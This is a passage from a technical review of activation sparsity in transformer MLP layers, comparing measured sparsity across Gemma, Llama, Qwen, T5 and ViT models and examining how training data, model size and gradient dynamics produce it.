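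Much of this difference comes from the cutoffs rather than the rules themselves. With p = 0.8, top-p would also keep three neurons. But the two rules can rank neurons differently if the output weights differ in length. If the last neuron's output weights had length 20, its contribution would be as large as the second neuron's. CETT would keep it, while top-p with p = 0.9 would still drop it, causing an error of 0.35 in the layer's output.

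Both rules are sensitive to outliers. If the first activation were 50 instead of 5, both would keep only that neuron, and the active fraction would be 10% even though the other nine activations hadn't changed. Real models have such outliers. According to *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, top-p measures some sparsity in the gates of Gemma 3 27B even at p = 1, probably because a few entries are so large that the smallest ones disappear in rounding.

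### How much can Gemma, Llama and Qwen do without?

That paper, by Szatkowski and colleagues, has the broadest measurements on models without ReLU. They applied top-p, with the same p in every layer, to 13 pretrained models from three families. They varied p to measure how average accuracy on nine benchmarks changed as they set more entries to zero. Critical sparsity is the largest share of entries they could remove while the model kept at least 99% of its original accuracy. The choice of rule matters less when the cutoff is tied to performance. Top-p and top-k, which keeps a fixed number of entries, gave very similar results, although a rule that kept entries above a set fraction of the largest one did worse in some settings.

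They tested each part of the gated MLP separately: the input to the layer, the gate activations, the second projection, and the product of the last two, which they call the intermediate activations. Each intermediate activation is the number that multiplies one neuron's output weights, so this column is the closest to a count of inactive neurons. The figures are critical sparsity in percent:

| Model | Layer input | Gate | Second projection | Intermediate |
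|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.5 | 22.8 | 33.0 | 50.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.6 | 28.5 | 39.7 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.0 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.8 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.1 | 26.5 | 28.8 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.9 | 25.5 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.3 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 42.0 | 17.2 | 29.2 | 46.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 40.1 | 25.9 | 35.5 | 50.5 |
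| Qwen 2.5 3B | 39.4 | 39.6 | 43.5 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.9 | 37.3 | 43.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 47.4 | 48.0 | 52.3 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 54.1 | 40.2 | 52.5 | 65.7 |

In every model, the intermediate activations tolerate the most removal, between 44% and 74%. So these models need between 26% and 56% of their neurons on an average token, while T5 and OPT, which use ReLU, activate around 3% or 4%.

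Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, since a cutoff tuned to each layer might remove more activations. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a higher tolerance in *Prox*. When they removed the 70% of intermediate activations with the smallest absolute values, perplexity rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tested. The two results are hard to compare because Szatkowski and colleagues limited the loss of benchmark accuracy, while perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

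In 10 of the 13 models, the layer input tolerates more removal than the gate does, and in the other three it is behind by about two points at most. This is surprising because the layer input passes through no activation function on its way into the MLP, so nothing has pushed its entries towards zero. If SiLU and GELU switched neurons off much as ReLU does, one would expect the gate to be clearly ahead.

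Larger models generally tolerate more sparsity. In Gemma, critical sparsity for intermediate activations rises at every step in size, from 50.2% to 74.1%, and in Llama it rises from 44.4% to 51.9%. The trend is less regular in Qwen, where the 3B model tolerates more than the 7B and 32B models. The researchers suspect this is because Qwen's width and depth don't grow together (the 3B model has 36 layers and the 7B model has 28). They also found that the effective rank of the activations, roughly the number of independent directions over which they spread, falls relative to the size of the vector as models grow. This fits the idea that larger models have more redundancy. But gate and intermediate activations have similar effective ranks and very different critical sparsity, so effective rank can't fully explain how much sparsity a model tolerates.

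The results also vary by task. Models tend to tolerate more removal on benchmarks where they score higher, but the trend is not clear. For example, in LLaDA-8B, a language model that produces text by filling in masked tokens over several steps, the critical sparsity for intermediate activations ranges from 51% on WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, to 83% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. Some of this variation may be noise, because a 1% loss is only seven answers for a model that answers 700 out of 1,000 questions correctly.

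Further training can also raise or lower the tolerance. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised the intermediate figure from 74.1% to 84.1% for Gemma 3 27B and from 51.9% to 62.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it from 71.2% to 59.8% for Qwen 2.5 3B. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the individual experts tolerated about as much removal as ordinary MLPs, with less variation between tasks. The neurons removed within these experts are in addition to the 120 of 128 experts that the model already skips for each token.

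### Removable is not the same as silent

A critical sparsity of 70% shows that a model can work without the output of 70% of its neurons on a typical token. It doesn't show that those neurons are switched off, because there are more ordinary reasons why the model might work without them.

*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy et al., 2024) found that the inputs to the MLPs of Llama-3-8B roughly follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If the entries of such a vector were independent random draws, the smallest 35% would hold only 10% of the summed absolute values, so top-p with p = 0.9 would remove about 35% of the entries. Intermediate activations have a sharper peak at zero, but multiplication alone could produce one, without any activation function. If each entry is the product of two independent normal draws, the share that top-p removes rises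 to 48%. Multiplication may therefore explain part of the gap between the input and intermediate columns.

Removing small activations also has a price, whereas skipping a ReLU model's exact zeros costs nothing. When Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues set the smallest entries to zero at the input of every weight matrix in Llama-3-8B, including those in attention, perplexity rose steadily:

| Entries removed | Perplexity |
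|---|---|
| 0% | 5.87 |
| 25% | 5.94 |
| 40% | 6.21 |
| 50% | 6.67 |
| 65% | 9.06 |

No point in this series separates the useless entries from the useful ones. A small entry can also have a large effect if it is multiplied by large weights.

In *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) partly repaired this kind of damage. Removing half of the activation entries in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model raised its perplexity from 12.14 to 17.03. They then added learned vectors to the layers and trained only these vectors to bring the model's predictions closer to the original's. Perplexity fell to 15.43, reversing about a third of the increase. The vectors were the same for every token, so they couldn't restore anything specific to a token. The small activations therefore probably had a steady combined effect, much like a bias, that the rest of the model had learned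 to rely on. The vectors may also compensate for other distortions, so the result doesn't directly measure what the small activations did, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they did nothing.

Small negative gate values can even have the specific role of reversing the sign of a neuron's contribution. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, illustrate this with a neuron that strengthens the prediction of "review" when the model predicts a verb, and weakens it when the model slightly favours a non-verb. ReLU would output zero in the second case. The paper reports neurons in trained models that clearly depart from ReLU's behaviour in this way.

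Critical sparsity isn't a fixed property of an architecture either. In *SGA-Sparse*, Yin and Li (2026) ran Llama 3.2 3B with only a quarter of its neurons on each token, chosen by the size of either their gate values or their second projections. Without further training, average accuracy was 12.9 points lower when neurons were chosen by gate value, because gate values leave out the second projection. The difference disappeared after they continued training with the restriction in place. With only 15% of the neurons in use, choosing by gate value ended up 1.5 points ahead.

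After about 30 billion tokens of such training, Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters still used SiLU but activated 15% to 25% of their neurons per token, and they scored 0.2 to 2.7 points below the originals. The original 3B model could lose only about half of its intermediate activations before its accuracy fell by 1%, so the training reduced the number of neurons it needed.

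## Does sparsity grow with training, data and model size?

ReLU transformers become much sparser early in training. With more data after that, they become slightly sparser, while SiLU models become denser. Researchers disagree about whether larger models are sparser, partly because they enlarge models and measure sparsity in different ways.

### Most of the change happens early

Li and colleagues recorded the active fraction of every MLP layer while T5-Base was training. It started at about 50%, fell quickly to a few percent and stayed fairly stable until the end. Their standard run had 100,000 steps, each with 256 encoder sequences of 512 tokens, for a total of about 13 billion encoder tokens.

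In BERT, pre-activations were centred on zero at the start of training, but their average soon became negative. If the pre-activations in a layer follow a normal distribution, their average has to be about 1.9 standard deviations below zero for only 2.7% of them to be positive.

The early fall in nonzero activations occurs across different training tasks. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Benefit of Activation Sparsity in Pre-training*, followed GPT, BERT and T5 models with about 100 million parameters for 150,000 steps. The share of zeros rose from about 50% to about 90% in the first 20,000 steps and then fluctuated around that level. In the six-layer model of Wild and Anderson, sparsity had mostly settled by step 70,000 of a million. However, one vision model discussed later in the report lost some of its sparsity late in training.

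Neurons can keep changing which other neurons they fire with after the active fraction has stabilized. At each checkpoint, Zhang and colleagues grouped neurons that tended to fire together, then compared the groupings using a score that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The score for successive checkpoints reached about 0.9 only after 50,000 steps, long after the active fraction had levelled off. Checkpoints that were far apart still had low scores late in training.

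### More data has opposite effects on ReLU and SiLU models

Luo and colleagues made the most detailed study of how sparsity depends on data. They trained ReLU and SiLU versions of gated models at five sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The two versions performed about equally well. They measured the active fraction with CETT-PPL-1%, which counts the neurons needed to keep perplexity within 1% of its original value.

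The researchers left out the warm-up period because early checkpoints gave unstable results. For each model, they chose one error target based on its last five checkpoints and applied it to all the earlier ones. Their curves therefore show how the number of neurons needed to reproduce a layer's output to a fixed accuracy changes during training.

For ReLU models, the active fraction A after D billion tokens followed

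A(D) = exp(−cD^α + b) + A₀

and for SiLU models it followed

A(D) = A₀ − c/D^α

Each model has its own fitted constants, with c and α always positive. A₀ is the active fraction in the limit of unlimited data. As D grows, the exponential term in the ReLU formula shrinks towards zero, so the active fraction falls towards A₀. The subtracted term in the SiLU formula also shrinks, so the active fraction rises towards A₀.

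For the 1.2-billion-parameter ReLU model, α is 1.33, b is −3.89, c is 0.000903 and A₀ is 0.0782. After 100 billion tokens, D^α is about 457, which gives

A = exp(−0.413 − 3.89) + 0.0782 = 0.0135 + 0.0782 = 0.0917

or 9.2% active. The same calculation for other amounts of data, and for the smallest models, gives these active fractions:

| Training tokens | ReLU, 0.1B | ReLU, 1.2B | SiLU, 0.1B | SiLU, 1.2B |
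|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 7.9% | 9.8% | 37.5% | 32.4% |
| 100 billion | 6.7% | 9.2% | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| 500 billion | 6.4% | 7.9% | 40.4% | 38.1% |
| Limit | 6.1% | 7.8% | 40.9% | 38.2% |

Training on 500 billion tokens instead of 10 billion lowers the active fraction of the larger ReLU model by only about two percentage points, much less than the early fall from 50%. The curves don't describe that early fall. Extended back to zero tokens, the 1.2B curve would start at 9.9% rather than 50%, and the 0.1B curve would start above 100%, which is impossible.

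This slow decline is compatible with the plateau in T5. The model closest in size to T5-Base that Luo and colleagues trained has 0.2 billion parameters. Its fitted curve shows the active fraction falling from 10.3% after 1 billion tokens to 8.7% after 13 billion. Li and colleagues stopped training at about 13 billion tokens and plotted their percentages on a logarithmic scale, where such a decline would look almost flat next to the initial drop.

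The active fraction also took much longer to settle than the training loss. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that neurons continue to specialise while the loss barely improves, and suggest using sparsity to monitor training. The changing groups of neurons in the smaller GPT, BERT and T5 models fit this interpretation. But SiLU models become denser with more data, although they learn the same task about as well. If their neurons specialise too, a falling active fraction can't be a general sign of specialisation.

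### Deeper and wider T5 models

Li and colleagues varied the depth and width of T5 separately, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In a 32-layer version, many of the middle layers had fewer than 1% of their neurons active, while every layer in the shallower versions had more than 1% active. They cautiously conclude that deeper transformers are sparser.

The width experiment varied only the number of neurons per MLP layer. Wider layers had more active neurons but a lower active fraction, because the number of active neurons grew more slowly than the width. For example, suppose 83 of a layer's 3,072 neurons are active on an average token, or 2.7%. If a layer four times as wide has 166 active neurons, the count has doubled but the active fraction has halved to 1.35%.

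If the number of active neurons grows in proportion to W^β, where W is the width, the active fraction changes in proportion to W^(β−1). The fraction stays the same at every width if β = 1, and the number stays the same if β = 0. Li and colleagues' results fall between these two cases. One possible reason is that the extra neurons in a wide layer respond to rarer patterns. A neuron that is active only on the word "weather" adds one to the width, but it adds to the number of active neurons only when that word appears.

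The number of active neurons determines how much arithmetic the output weights require, so a wider layer still needs more arithmetic even though a smaller fraction of its neurons is active. This number is also more natural than the fraction to compare with the number of features in a token, since adding neurons to a model doesn't change the text.

The active fraction also fell with width in other networks. In ResNet-18, doubling and quadrupling the number of channels lowered the fraction in every layer except the last. Wild and Anderson confirmed the effect of width in their transformers, but found no clear trend in the number of neurons active per token across models with 6, 10 and 14 layers.

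Width may also have a different effect in a network that is too small to fit its data. Li and colleagues trained simple two-layer networks with 32 to 131,072 neurons. On images of handwritten digits, which even the narrow networks could learn, the active fraction fell as width increased. When they replaced the images and labels with random ones that stayed the same throughout training, the active fraction rose with width until the networks were just large enough to fit the data, then fell. Language models rarely come close to fitting all of their training text, so it is hard to say which side of such a peak they would be on.

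### When the whole model grows

Luo and colleagues enlarged all the dimensions of the model together. Every layer had 2.5 times as many neurons as the token's vector had entries. They also kept the width-depth ratio, which is the length of this vector divided by the number of layers, between 48 and 56. With these proportions fixed, the limits hardly changed:

| Parameters | ReLU limit | SiLU limit |
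|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 6.1% | 40.9% |
| 0.2 billion | 6.7% | 39.0% |
| 0.4 billion | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| 0.8 billion | 7.2% | 38.3% |
| 1.2 billion | 7.8% | 38.2% |

The ReLU models get slightly denser with size, with limits rising from 6.1% to 7.8%, but this is probably not a lasting trend. As a test at larger scale, a 2.4-billion-parameter ReLU model with a similar shape was trained on nearly 800 billion tokens. The same type of curve fitted it well, with a limit of 6.48%, which is lower than for all but the smallest model. By its fitted curve, the 2.4B model still had 9.1% of its neurons active after 100 billion tokens, so someone who stopped training there would have overestimated the limit considerably.

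Model shape affected sparsity about as much as size did. In 0.1-billion-parameter ReLU models with nine different width-depth ratios, the limit rose linearly with the ratio up to about 114, so deep, narrow models were sparser. Above 114, it fluctuated around 8%. Very deep and narrow models trained badly, however, and the researchers recommend a ratio between 74 and 282 for this size, near the lower end if the aim is a sparse model.

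### Does specialisation explain why size matters so little?

Luo and colleagues explain the weak effect of size by proposing that neurons specialise in much the same way in small and large models. As evidence, they report that the distribution of how often neurons were active on four parts of the training data looked similar at every model size, except in the first and last layers. Most of the 71,549 vocabulary tokens they compared also activated about the same share of neurons whatever the size of the model.

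They then assume that neurons form groups with different functions, and that each group takes up the same share of the neurons in every model. If a group contains 5% of the neurons in a small model, it also contains 5% in a large one. The measurements show only how often neurons were active and how many each token activated, so two models could match on both even if their neurons did quite different things.

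From this assumption, the researchers try to derive why smaller models approach their limits faster. If a layer has n neurons and the groups have sizes t₁, t₂, …, t_G, the number of ways to fill the groups is

T(n) = C(n, t₁) × C(n, t₂) × … × C(n, t_G)

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t neurons out of n. This number grows extremely fast. A group containing a tenth of the neurons can be chosen in 10 ways from 10 neurons, in 190 ways from 20, and in about 17 trillion ways from 100. The researchers argue that a larger model therefore needs more training to settle on a stable arrangement.

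But the number of possible arrangements is a poor guide to how long training takes. Before training, the neurons are interchangeable, and swapping two of them along with all their weights doesn't change the model's output. Most arrangements are therefore equally good versions of the same solution, so widening a layer increases the number of acceptable outcomes as well as the number of possible ones. Gradient descent also adjusts all the neurons at once instead of trying arrangements one by one.

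It is unclear whether smaller models converge faster. Luo and colleagues conclude that they do by comparing the slopes of the models' curves at the same number of training tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted ReLU curve for the 0.1B model is about seven times as steep as the one for the 1.2B model. But at 200 tokens per parameter, the 0.1B model's active fraction is still about 1.3 percentage points above its limit, while the 1.2B model's is only about 0.5 points above. The smaller model's active fraction falls faster at first but then approaches its limit slowly.

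### Why do claims about size disagree?

Li and colleagues concluded that larger models are sparser, whereas Luo and colleagues found that the limit hardly depends on size. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski and colleagues found that larger models generally tolerate the removal of more activations. The studies differ in several ways:

| | Li and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Szatkowski and colleagues |
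|---|---|---|---|
| What grows | Depth or MLP width, one at a time | All dimensions together | Whatever the developers changed |
| Type of MLP | Ungated, ReLU | Gated, ReLU or SiLU | Gated, SiLU or GELU |
| Amount of training | About 13 billion encoder tokens | Fitted limit for unlimited data | Finished models |
| What they measure | Nonzero activations | Neurons needed to keep perplexity within 1% | Activations removable for a 1% loss of accuracy |

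The best way to reconcile the T5 results with the flat limits is to compare the models' shapes. Adding layers to T5 without lengthening its vectors lowers its width-depth ratio, and lowering that ratio also made the 0.1-billion-parameter models sparser. T5-Large, T5-3B and T5-11B have the same number of layers and the same vector length of 1,024, but their MLP layers have 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 neurons, or 4, 16 and 64 neurons per vector entry. Luo and colleagues kept this number at 2.5 in every model they trained. Perhaps the active fraction falls when the number of neurons per entry rises and stays about the same when the whole model grows in proportion, but nobody has tested this directly.

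Training length is a weaker explanation for why larger T5 models look sparser. With the same amount of data, Luo and colleagues' larger ReLU models are mostly denser than their smaller ones, so stopping T5's training early would not have made its larger versions look sparser. With SiLU, short training does exaggerate how much sparser larger models are. The share of neurons the 1.2B model needs is 5 percentage points lower than the 0.1B model's after 10 billion tokens, but only about 2 points lower after 100 billion. This exaggeration would hardly matter for models trained on trillions of tokens.

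Larger models probably tolerate more removal partly because they are more robust to error, which is a different property from having fewer active neurons. Critical sparsity depends on both how unevenly the activations are distributed and how much error the model can tolerate. When Szatkowski and colleagues removed small entries from both the layer input and the intermediate activations, larger models stayed accurate with a smaller fraction of the summed absolute values remaining. They could therefore lose more entries even if their activations were no more concentrated in a few neurons. For a given fraction, gate sparsity was also similar in the middle layers of the Gemma and Qwen models compared in the study.

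That can't be the whole explanation, because CETT-PPL-1% also depends on how much error a model can absorb, and it varies only slightly with model size. But Luo and colleagues' largest SiLU model has 1.2 billion parameters, while Szatkowski and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion. The SiLU limit falls slightly with size, by 2.7 points, so the effect may be larger in bigger models.

Other results are harder to reconcile with a constant active fraction, which would make the number of active neurons grow in proportion to width. In the wider T5 models, the number grew more slowly than that. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, it fell from an average of 39 active neurons per layer in a 0.5-billion-parameter model to 24 in a 2-billion-parameter model. Those models were trained with a penalty on the average absolute activation, so their sparsity was not entirely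 natural. But each activation contributes less to the average in a larger model, so the penalty might be expected to push activations towards zero less strongly. The larger model was also trained on four times as much data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The OPT models are the clearest exception to the flat limits. Voita and colleagues found that larger OPT models had more dead neurons and that their remaining neurons were active less often, but only in the first half of the network. Unlike the wider T5 models, the larger OPT models differed in more than MLP width, so the trend can't be attributed to wider MLPs alone. Differences in measurement could explain the exception. Voita and colleagues counted every nonzero activation, while Luo and colleagues ignored the weak ones, which made up more than half of the total in their 0.8-billion-parameter ReLU model. Larger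 models might therefore have fewer weak activations while still needing about the same share of their neurons. Counting exact zeros in all of the ReLU models that Luo and colleagues trained would show whether this is true.

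## Does the sparsity come from the data or from the training process?

Activation sparsity doesn't require natural data. A vision transformer trained on random images or random labels still becomes sparse, although the data affect how sparse it gets and in which layers. The main alternative explanation is that gradient descent begins by shrinking the outputs of active neurons, whatever the data. A theorem supports this for the first step of training, but it explains the shrinking better than it explains why activations reach zero.

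### Three controls on a vision transformer

Li and colleagues tested three possible causes of sparsity in ViT, using a dataset of 14 million images in 21,000 classes. In each test, they removed the suspected cause and checked whether the MLP layers still became sparse.

The researchers first tested whether the sparsity comes from the labels. Labels sort images into meaningful classes, so a network might become sparse by using different neurons for different classes. The researchers replaced 50%, 70% or all of the labels with random ones, which they fixed before training so the model could still memorize them. The fraction of active neurons fell as the share of random labels rose to 70%, though it should have risen if meaningful labels caused the sparsity. When all the labels were random, the first five layers became sparser and the last seven denser, but every layer still had fewer than 10%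 of its neurons active.

Another possible cause is structure in the images. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows, and a model could use this to represent each one with a few neurons. To test this, the researchers replaced every image with independent random pixels, which also removed any connection between an image's content and its label. The first four layers became sparser than with natural images, and the last few became denser. Again, the share of active neurons stayed below 10% in every layer.

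The third possible cause is spare capacity. Large networks can memorise even a random dataset, so sparsity might appear because the model has more neurons than it needs to fit a finite training set. To test this, the researchers generated new random images and labels throughout training, so that no pair repeated and the model had nothing to memorise. The first four layers were again sparser than normal, but the next four were considerably denser, with about 10% to 20% of their neurons active.

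| Training data | Sparser than with real data | Denser than with real data | Active fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images, all labels random | First five layers | Last seven layers | Below 10% in every layer |
| Random pixels | First four layers | Last few layers | Below 10% in every layer |
| Endless random images and labels | First four layers | Fifth to eighth layers | About 10% to 20% in the middle layers |

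### What the controls rule out

Even in the densest of these layers, the share of active neurons is far below the 50% of an untrained layer. Sparsity can therefore appear in ViT without meaningful labels, natural images or a dataset small enough to memorise. The data still affect how sparse the layers are, because changing the data moved the share of active neurons in opposite directions in early and later layers, and endless random data raised it in some layers from below 10% to as much as 20%.

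Sparsity could also have different causes in different experiments. With endless random data, an image contains no information about its label, so the best a model can do is make the same prediction every time. Any MLP output that depends on the image can only make predictions worse, so the sparsity could result from suppressing such outputs. With natural images, the MLPs' outputs are useful, and neurons may be silent because each specialises in responding to something rare.

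A simpler network behaves as the first of these explanations predicts. Li and colleagues also trained networks with a single hidden layer on endless random images with ten random classes. Accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing, and the share of active neurons fell close to zero. The share did not fall close to zero in ViT's middle layers, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

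Li and colleagues write that labels, images and data-fitting all affect the level of sparsity but that none of them "fully explains" it, and they speculate that training dynamics may be responsible. Later papers often report a stronger conclusion. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2023) says that Li and colleagues eliminated the alternatives by experiment and attributed sparsity "solely to training dynamics". *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats this almost word for word. *Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) interprets the experiments as implicating the optimizer instead of the data. But if sparsity remains after a suspected cause is removed, that shows only that the cause isn't necessary, and it may still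 contribute when present.

Experiments on other networks also suggest that labels matter. In *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, Cornacchia, Hązła and colleagues (2021) trained a network with 600 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. With correct labels, 25% of the neurons were active on a typical image at the end of training. When each label had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one each time it was used, only 6% were active, and the network made fewer errors on new images. The drop in activity matches the initial fall in ViT, although ViT's wrong labels stayed the same throughout training.

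But random labels don't affect every network the same way. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained a convolutional image network on random labels and then on a second set of images. In one set-up, neurons in the later layers ended up responding to far fewer images, and most of the drop came suddenly after the switch to the second set. In another, with a different scale of initial weights and a different number of random classes, the activity of these neurons fell much less.

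### Nobody has run these controls on a language model

All of these controls used image models or small networks. Li and colleagues trained T5 only on real text, as did Wild and Anderson with their six-layer model. Shvetsov and colleagues report that 89% of pre-activations were negative in a 124-million-parameter GPT model with ReLU, which they also trained on real text. There seems to be no published language-model experiment comparable to the three on ViT.

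T5 is sparse after ordinary training, and so are Luo and colleagues' ReLU models, even though language models rarely fit all of their training text. This suggests that spare capacity to memorise a finite dataset is probably not the cause of sparsity in language models either.

The role of structure in text is less settled. A few words make up much of any text and most words are rare, so a neuron that detects one rare word is inactive on almost every token. Researchers could train one model on shuffled text, which keeps the word frequencies but destroys the grammar, and another on tokens drawn with equal probability, which removes both, to see how much of the sparsity depends on grammar and how much on word frequencies.

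### Why the first step shrinks active neurons

To support their suspicion about training dynamics, Li and colleagues prove a theorem about the gradient at the start of training. It applies to a network whose last hidden layer consists of ReLU neurons. If neuron i has pre-activation pᵢ and output weights vᵢ, the network's output is

f = Σⱼ ReLU(pⱼ) vⱼ

The squared-error loss for a target y is ½‖f − y‖². Raising the pre-activation of an active neuron i slightly moves the output in the direction of vᵢ, so the gradient of the loss is

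∂ℓ/∂pᵢ = (f − y) · vᵢ = pᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(pⱼ) vⱼ · vᵢ − y · vᵢ

The next step is to average this over random draws of the output weights. These have mean zero, and they are independent of each other, of the target and of the rest of the network. The products vⱼ · vᵢ and y · vᵢ therefore average to zero, which leaves

E[∂ℓ/∂pᵢ] = pᵢ E‖vᵢ‖²

At initialization, the expected gradient of the loss with respect to the pre-activation is positive for every active neuron, so gradient descent lowers these pre-activations on average. The untrained network's output is unrelated to the target, so each active neuron adds noise to the output, and reducing that noise reduces the error. The expected gradient does not depend on the target, so the result holds for random labels as well as real ones.

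Take two active neurons with pre-activations of 2 and 1, a single output and a target of 1. Each output weight is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, so there are four equally likely networks. The last column shows neuron 1's pre-activation after a gradient step of size 0.4. (For simplicity, the step changes the pre-activation directly, whereas real training changes the weights behind it.)

| Output weights of neurons 1 and 2 | Output | Output minus target | Gradient for neuron 1 | Neuron 1 after the step |
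|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 2.1 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| −0.5 and −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The average gradient of 0.5 matches the formula, which gives 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Neuron 1's pre-activation falls by 10% on average, from 2 to 1.8. The same calculation for neuron 2 gives an average gradient of 0.25 and a fall from 1 to 0.9, also 10%.

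Classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy loss, which penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. The theorem also covers this loss. If the entries of the output weights are independent, have mean zero and are not always zero, the expected gradient on any positive pre-activation is again positive. The label term averages to zero as before, leaving the sum of the neuron's output weights, each multiplied by the probability the model gives to the corresponding class. A larger weight raises the probability it is multiplied by, so positive weights count for more than negative ones and the sum is positive on average. Shvetsov and colleagues calculate that, when the network's outputs are small, the expected gradient is about (C − 1)/C² times the squared-error value, where C is the number of classes, or 9% of that value for ten classes.

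### How far does the theorem reach?

The theorem holds exactly only before the first update. After that, the output weights depend on the labels, and the label term no longer has to average to zero. Li and colleagues point this out. Most of the fall took about 20,000 steps in the small GPT, BERT and T5 models described earlier, so the theorem describes only the very beginning of it.

The theorem also covers only the last hidden layer, and even a transformer's last MLP doesn't quite have the required form. The model adds the MLP's output to the token's vector and normalises the result before making a prediction, and the theorem includes neither operation.

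The result is also an average over possible networks. In one of the four networks in the table, neuron 1's pre-activation went up. A real model has only one set of initial weights, and the pre-activation of any one neuron in it can go up or down. These differences should largely cancel across a layer with thousands of neurons, so the theorem is more informative about a layer than about a single neuron.

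The expected gradient is proportional to the pre-activation, so it vanishes as the pre-activation approaches zero. This is the most serious limit on using it to explain sparsity. If neuron 1's pre-activation kept shrinking by 10% per step, it would be about 0.70 after 10 steps and 0.01 after 50. By then the neuron would contribute almost nothing, but a count of nonzero activations would still include it. The same problem arises with cross-entropy. As a neuron's activation approaches zero, its output weights stop affecting the predicted probabilities, and the positive and negative weights cancel again.

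Shvetsov and colleagues extend the argument to earlier layers by treating everything after a layer as one large matrix of output weights. In their version, different neurons' effects on the output can overlap, which could leave some downward push on an activation even at zero, but these overlaps average to zero with the usual symmetric initial weights. Reversing the signs of all of a later neuron's input weights switches the neuron between active and inactive without changing the product of any two of those weights. The products therefore have the same average among active neurons as among all neurons, which is zero. So the expected gradient in earlier layers also shrinks activations without switching neurons off.

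### What could carry a neuron past zero?

Training may cause sparsity by taking steps large enough to overshoot. Cornacchia and colleagues prove that this happens in a simple network with one hidden layer, no biases and random labels that change at every step. Each input has a single entry equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere. The positive pre-activations start between 0 and 1, and each update raises or lowers an active one by exactly the learning rate. If the network is sufficiently wide and the learning rate is 1 or more, every neuron almost certainly ends up silent on every input. With a very small learning rate, the output still shrinks to nearly zero, but about half of the neurons or more remain active on each input, as many as before training.

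In practice, much smaller learning rates can be enough. In a network trained on handwritten digits with random labels, a rate of 0.001 silenced all the neurons. Li and colleagues also found that higher learning rates made their one-hidden-layer networks sparser, on both real and random data.

Even small steps can take a neuron's pre-activation below zero on some tokens, because its weights and bias are the same for all tokens. Suppose a neuron has a pre-activation of 2 on token A and 0.1 on token B, and the average squared length of its output weights is 0.25. The expected gradients are then 0.5 and 0.025, with a mean of 0.26. A step of size 0.4 lowers the bias by about 0.105, which reduces the pre-activation to 1.895 on token A and −0.005 on token B. The neuron is now inactive on token B and receives no gradient from it. If the expected gradient on token A were still 0.25 times the pre-activation,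 token A alone would lower the bias by another 0.095 in the next step, and the pre-activation on token B would fall to −0.10.

Cornacchia and colleagues observed this kind of switching off in networks that they trained on random labels. In networks with biases, the biases drifted down until the neurons stopped responding to almost all inputs. In networks without biases, the weights shrank towards zero but the neurons kept firing. The inputs came from a distribution symmetric around zero, so a neuron without a bias that was inactive on one input had to be active on its opposite.

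T5's MLPs have no biases, so biases can't explain their sparsity. But if the token vectors have a common direction, a neuron's weights along that direction can act like a bias, because changing them shifts the pre-activation the same way on every token. The silent neurons in the later layers of Wild and Anderson's untrained model are some evidence of such a direction.

Results with other activation functions also fit this explanation. If the activation function is f, the expected gradient in the squared-error case becomes f(pᵢ) f′(pᵢ) E‖vᵢ‖², where f′ is the slope of f. For the sigmoid, whose output and slope are always positive, the gradient pushes every pre-activation down. For tanh, a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1, it pushes positive pre-activations down and negative ones up, so the effects on a bias tend to cancel. Li and colleagues trained BERT with several activation functions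 and found that pre-activations in the first layer shifted towards negative values with ReLU, GELU and the sigmoid. With tanh, the pre-activations were distributed differently and the model didn't become sparse. The tanh model was also notably less accurate, so it may have differed in other ways.

### Negative weight drift

Shvetsov and colleagues propose a specific version of this mechanism and call it the precise cause of activation sparsity. A neuron's weight changes in proportion to the gradient on its pre-activation times the input to that weight. If the inputs have passed through ReLU, they are all non-negative, so a positive average gradient pushes the neuron's weights down. Negative weights on non-negative inputs then lower the pre-activation for every example, and some pre-activations drop below zero.

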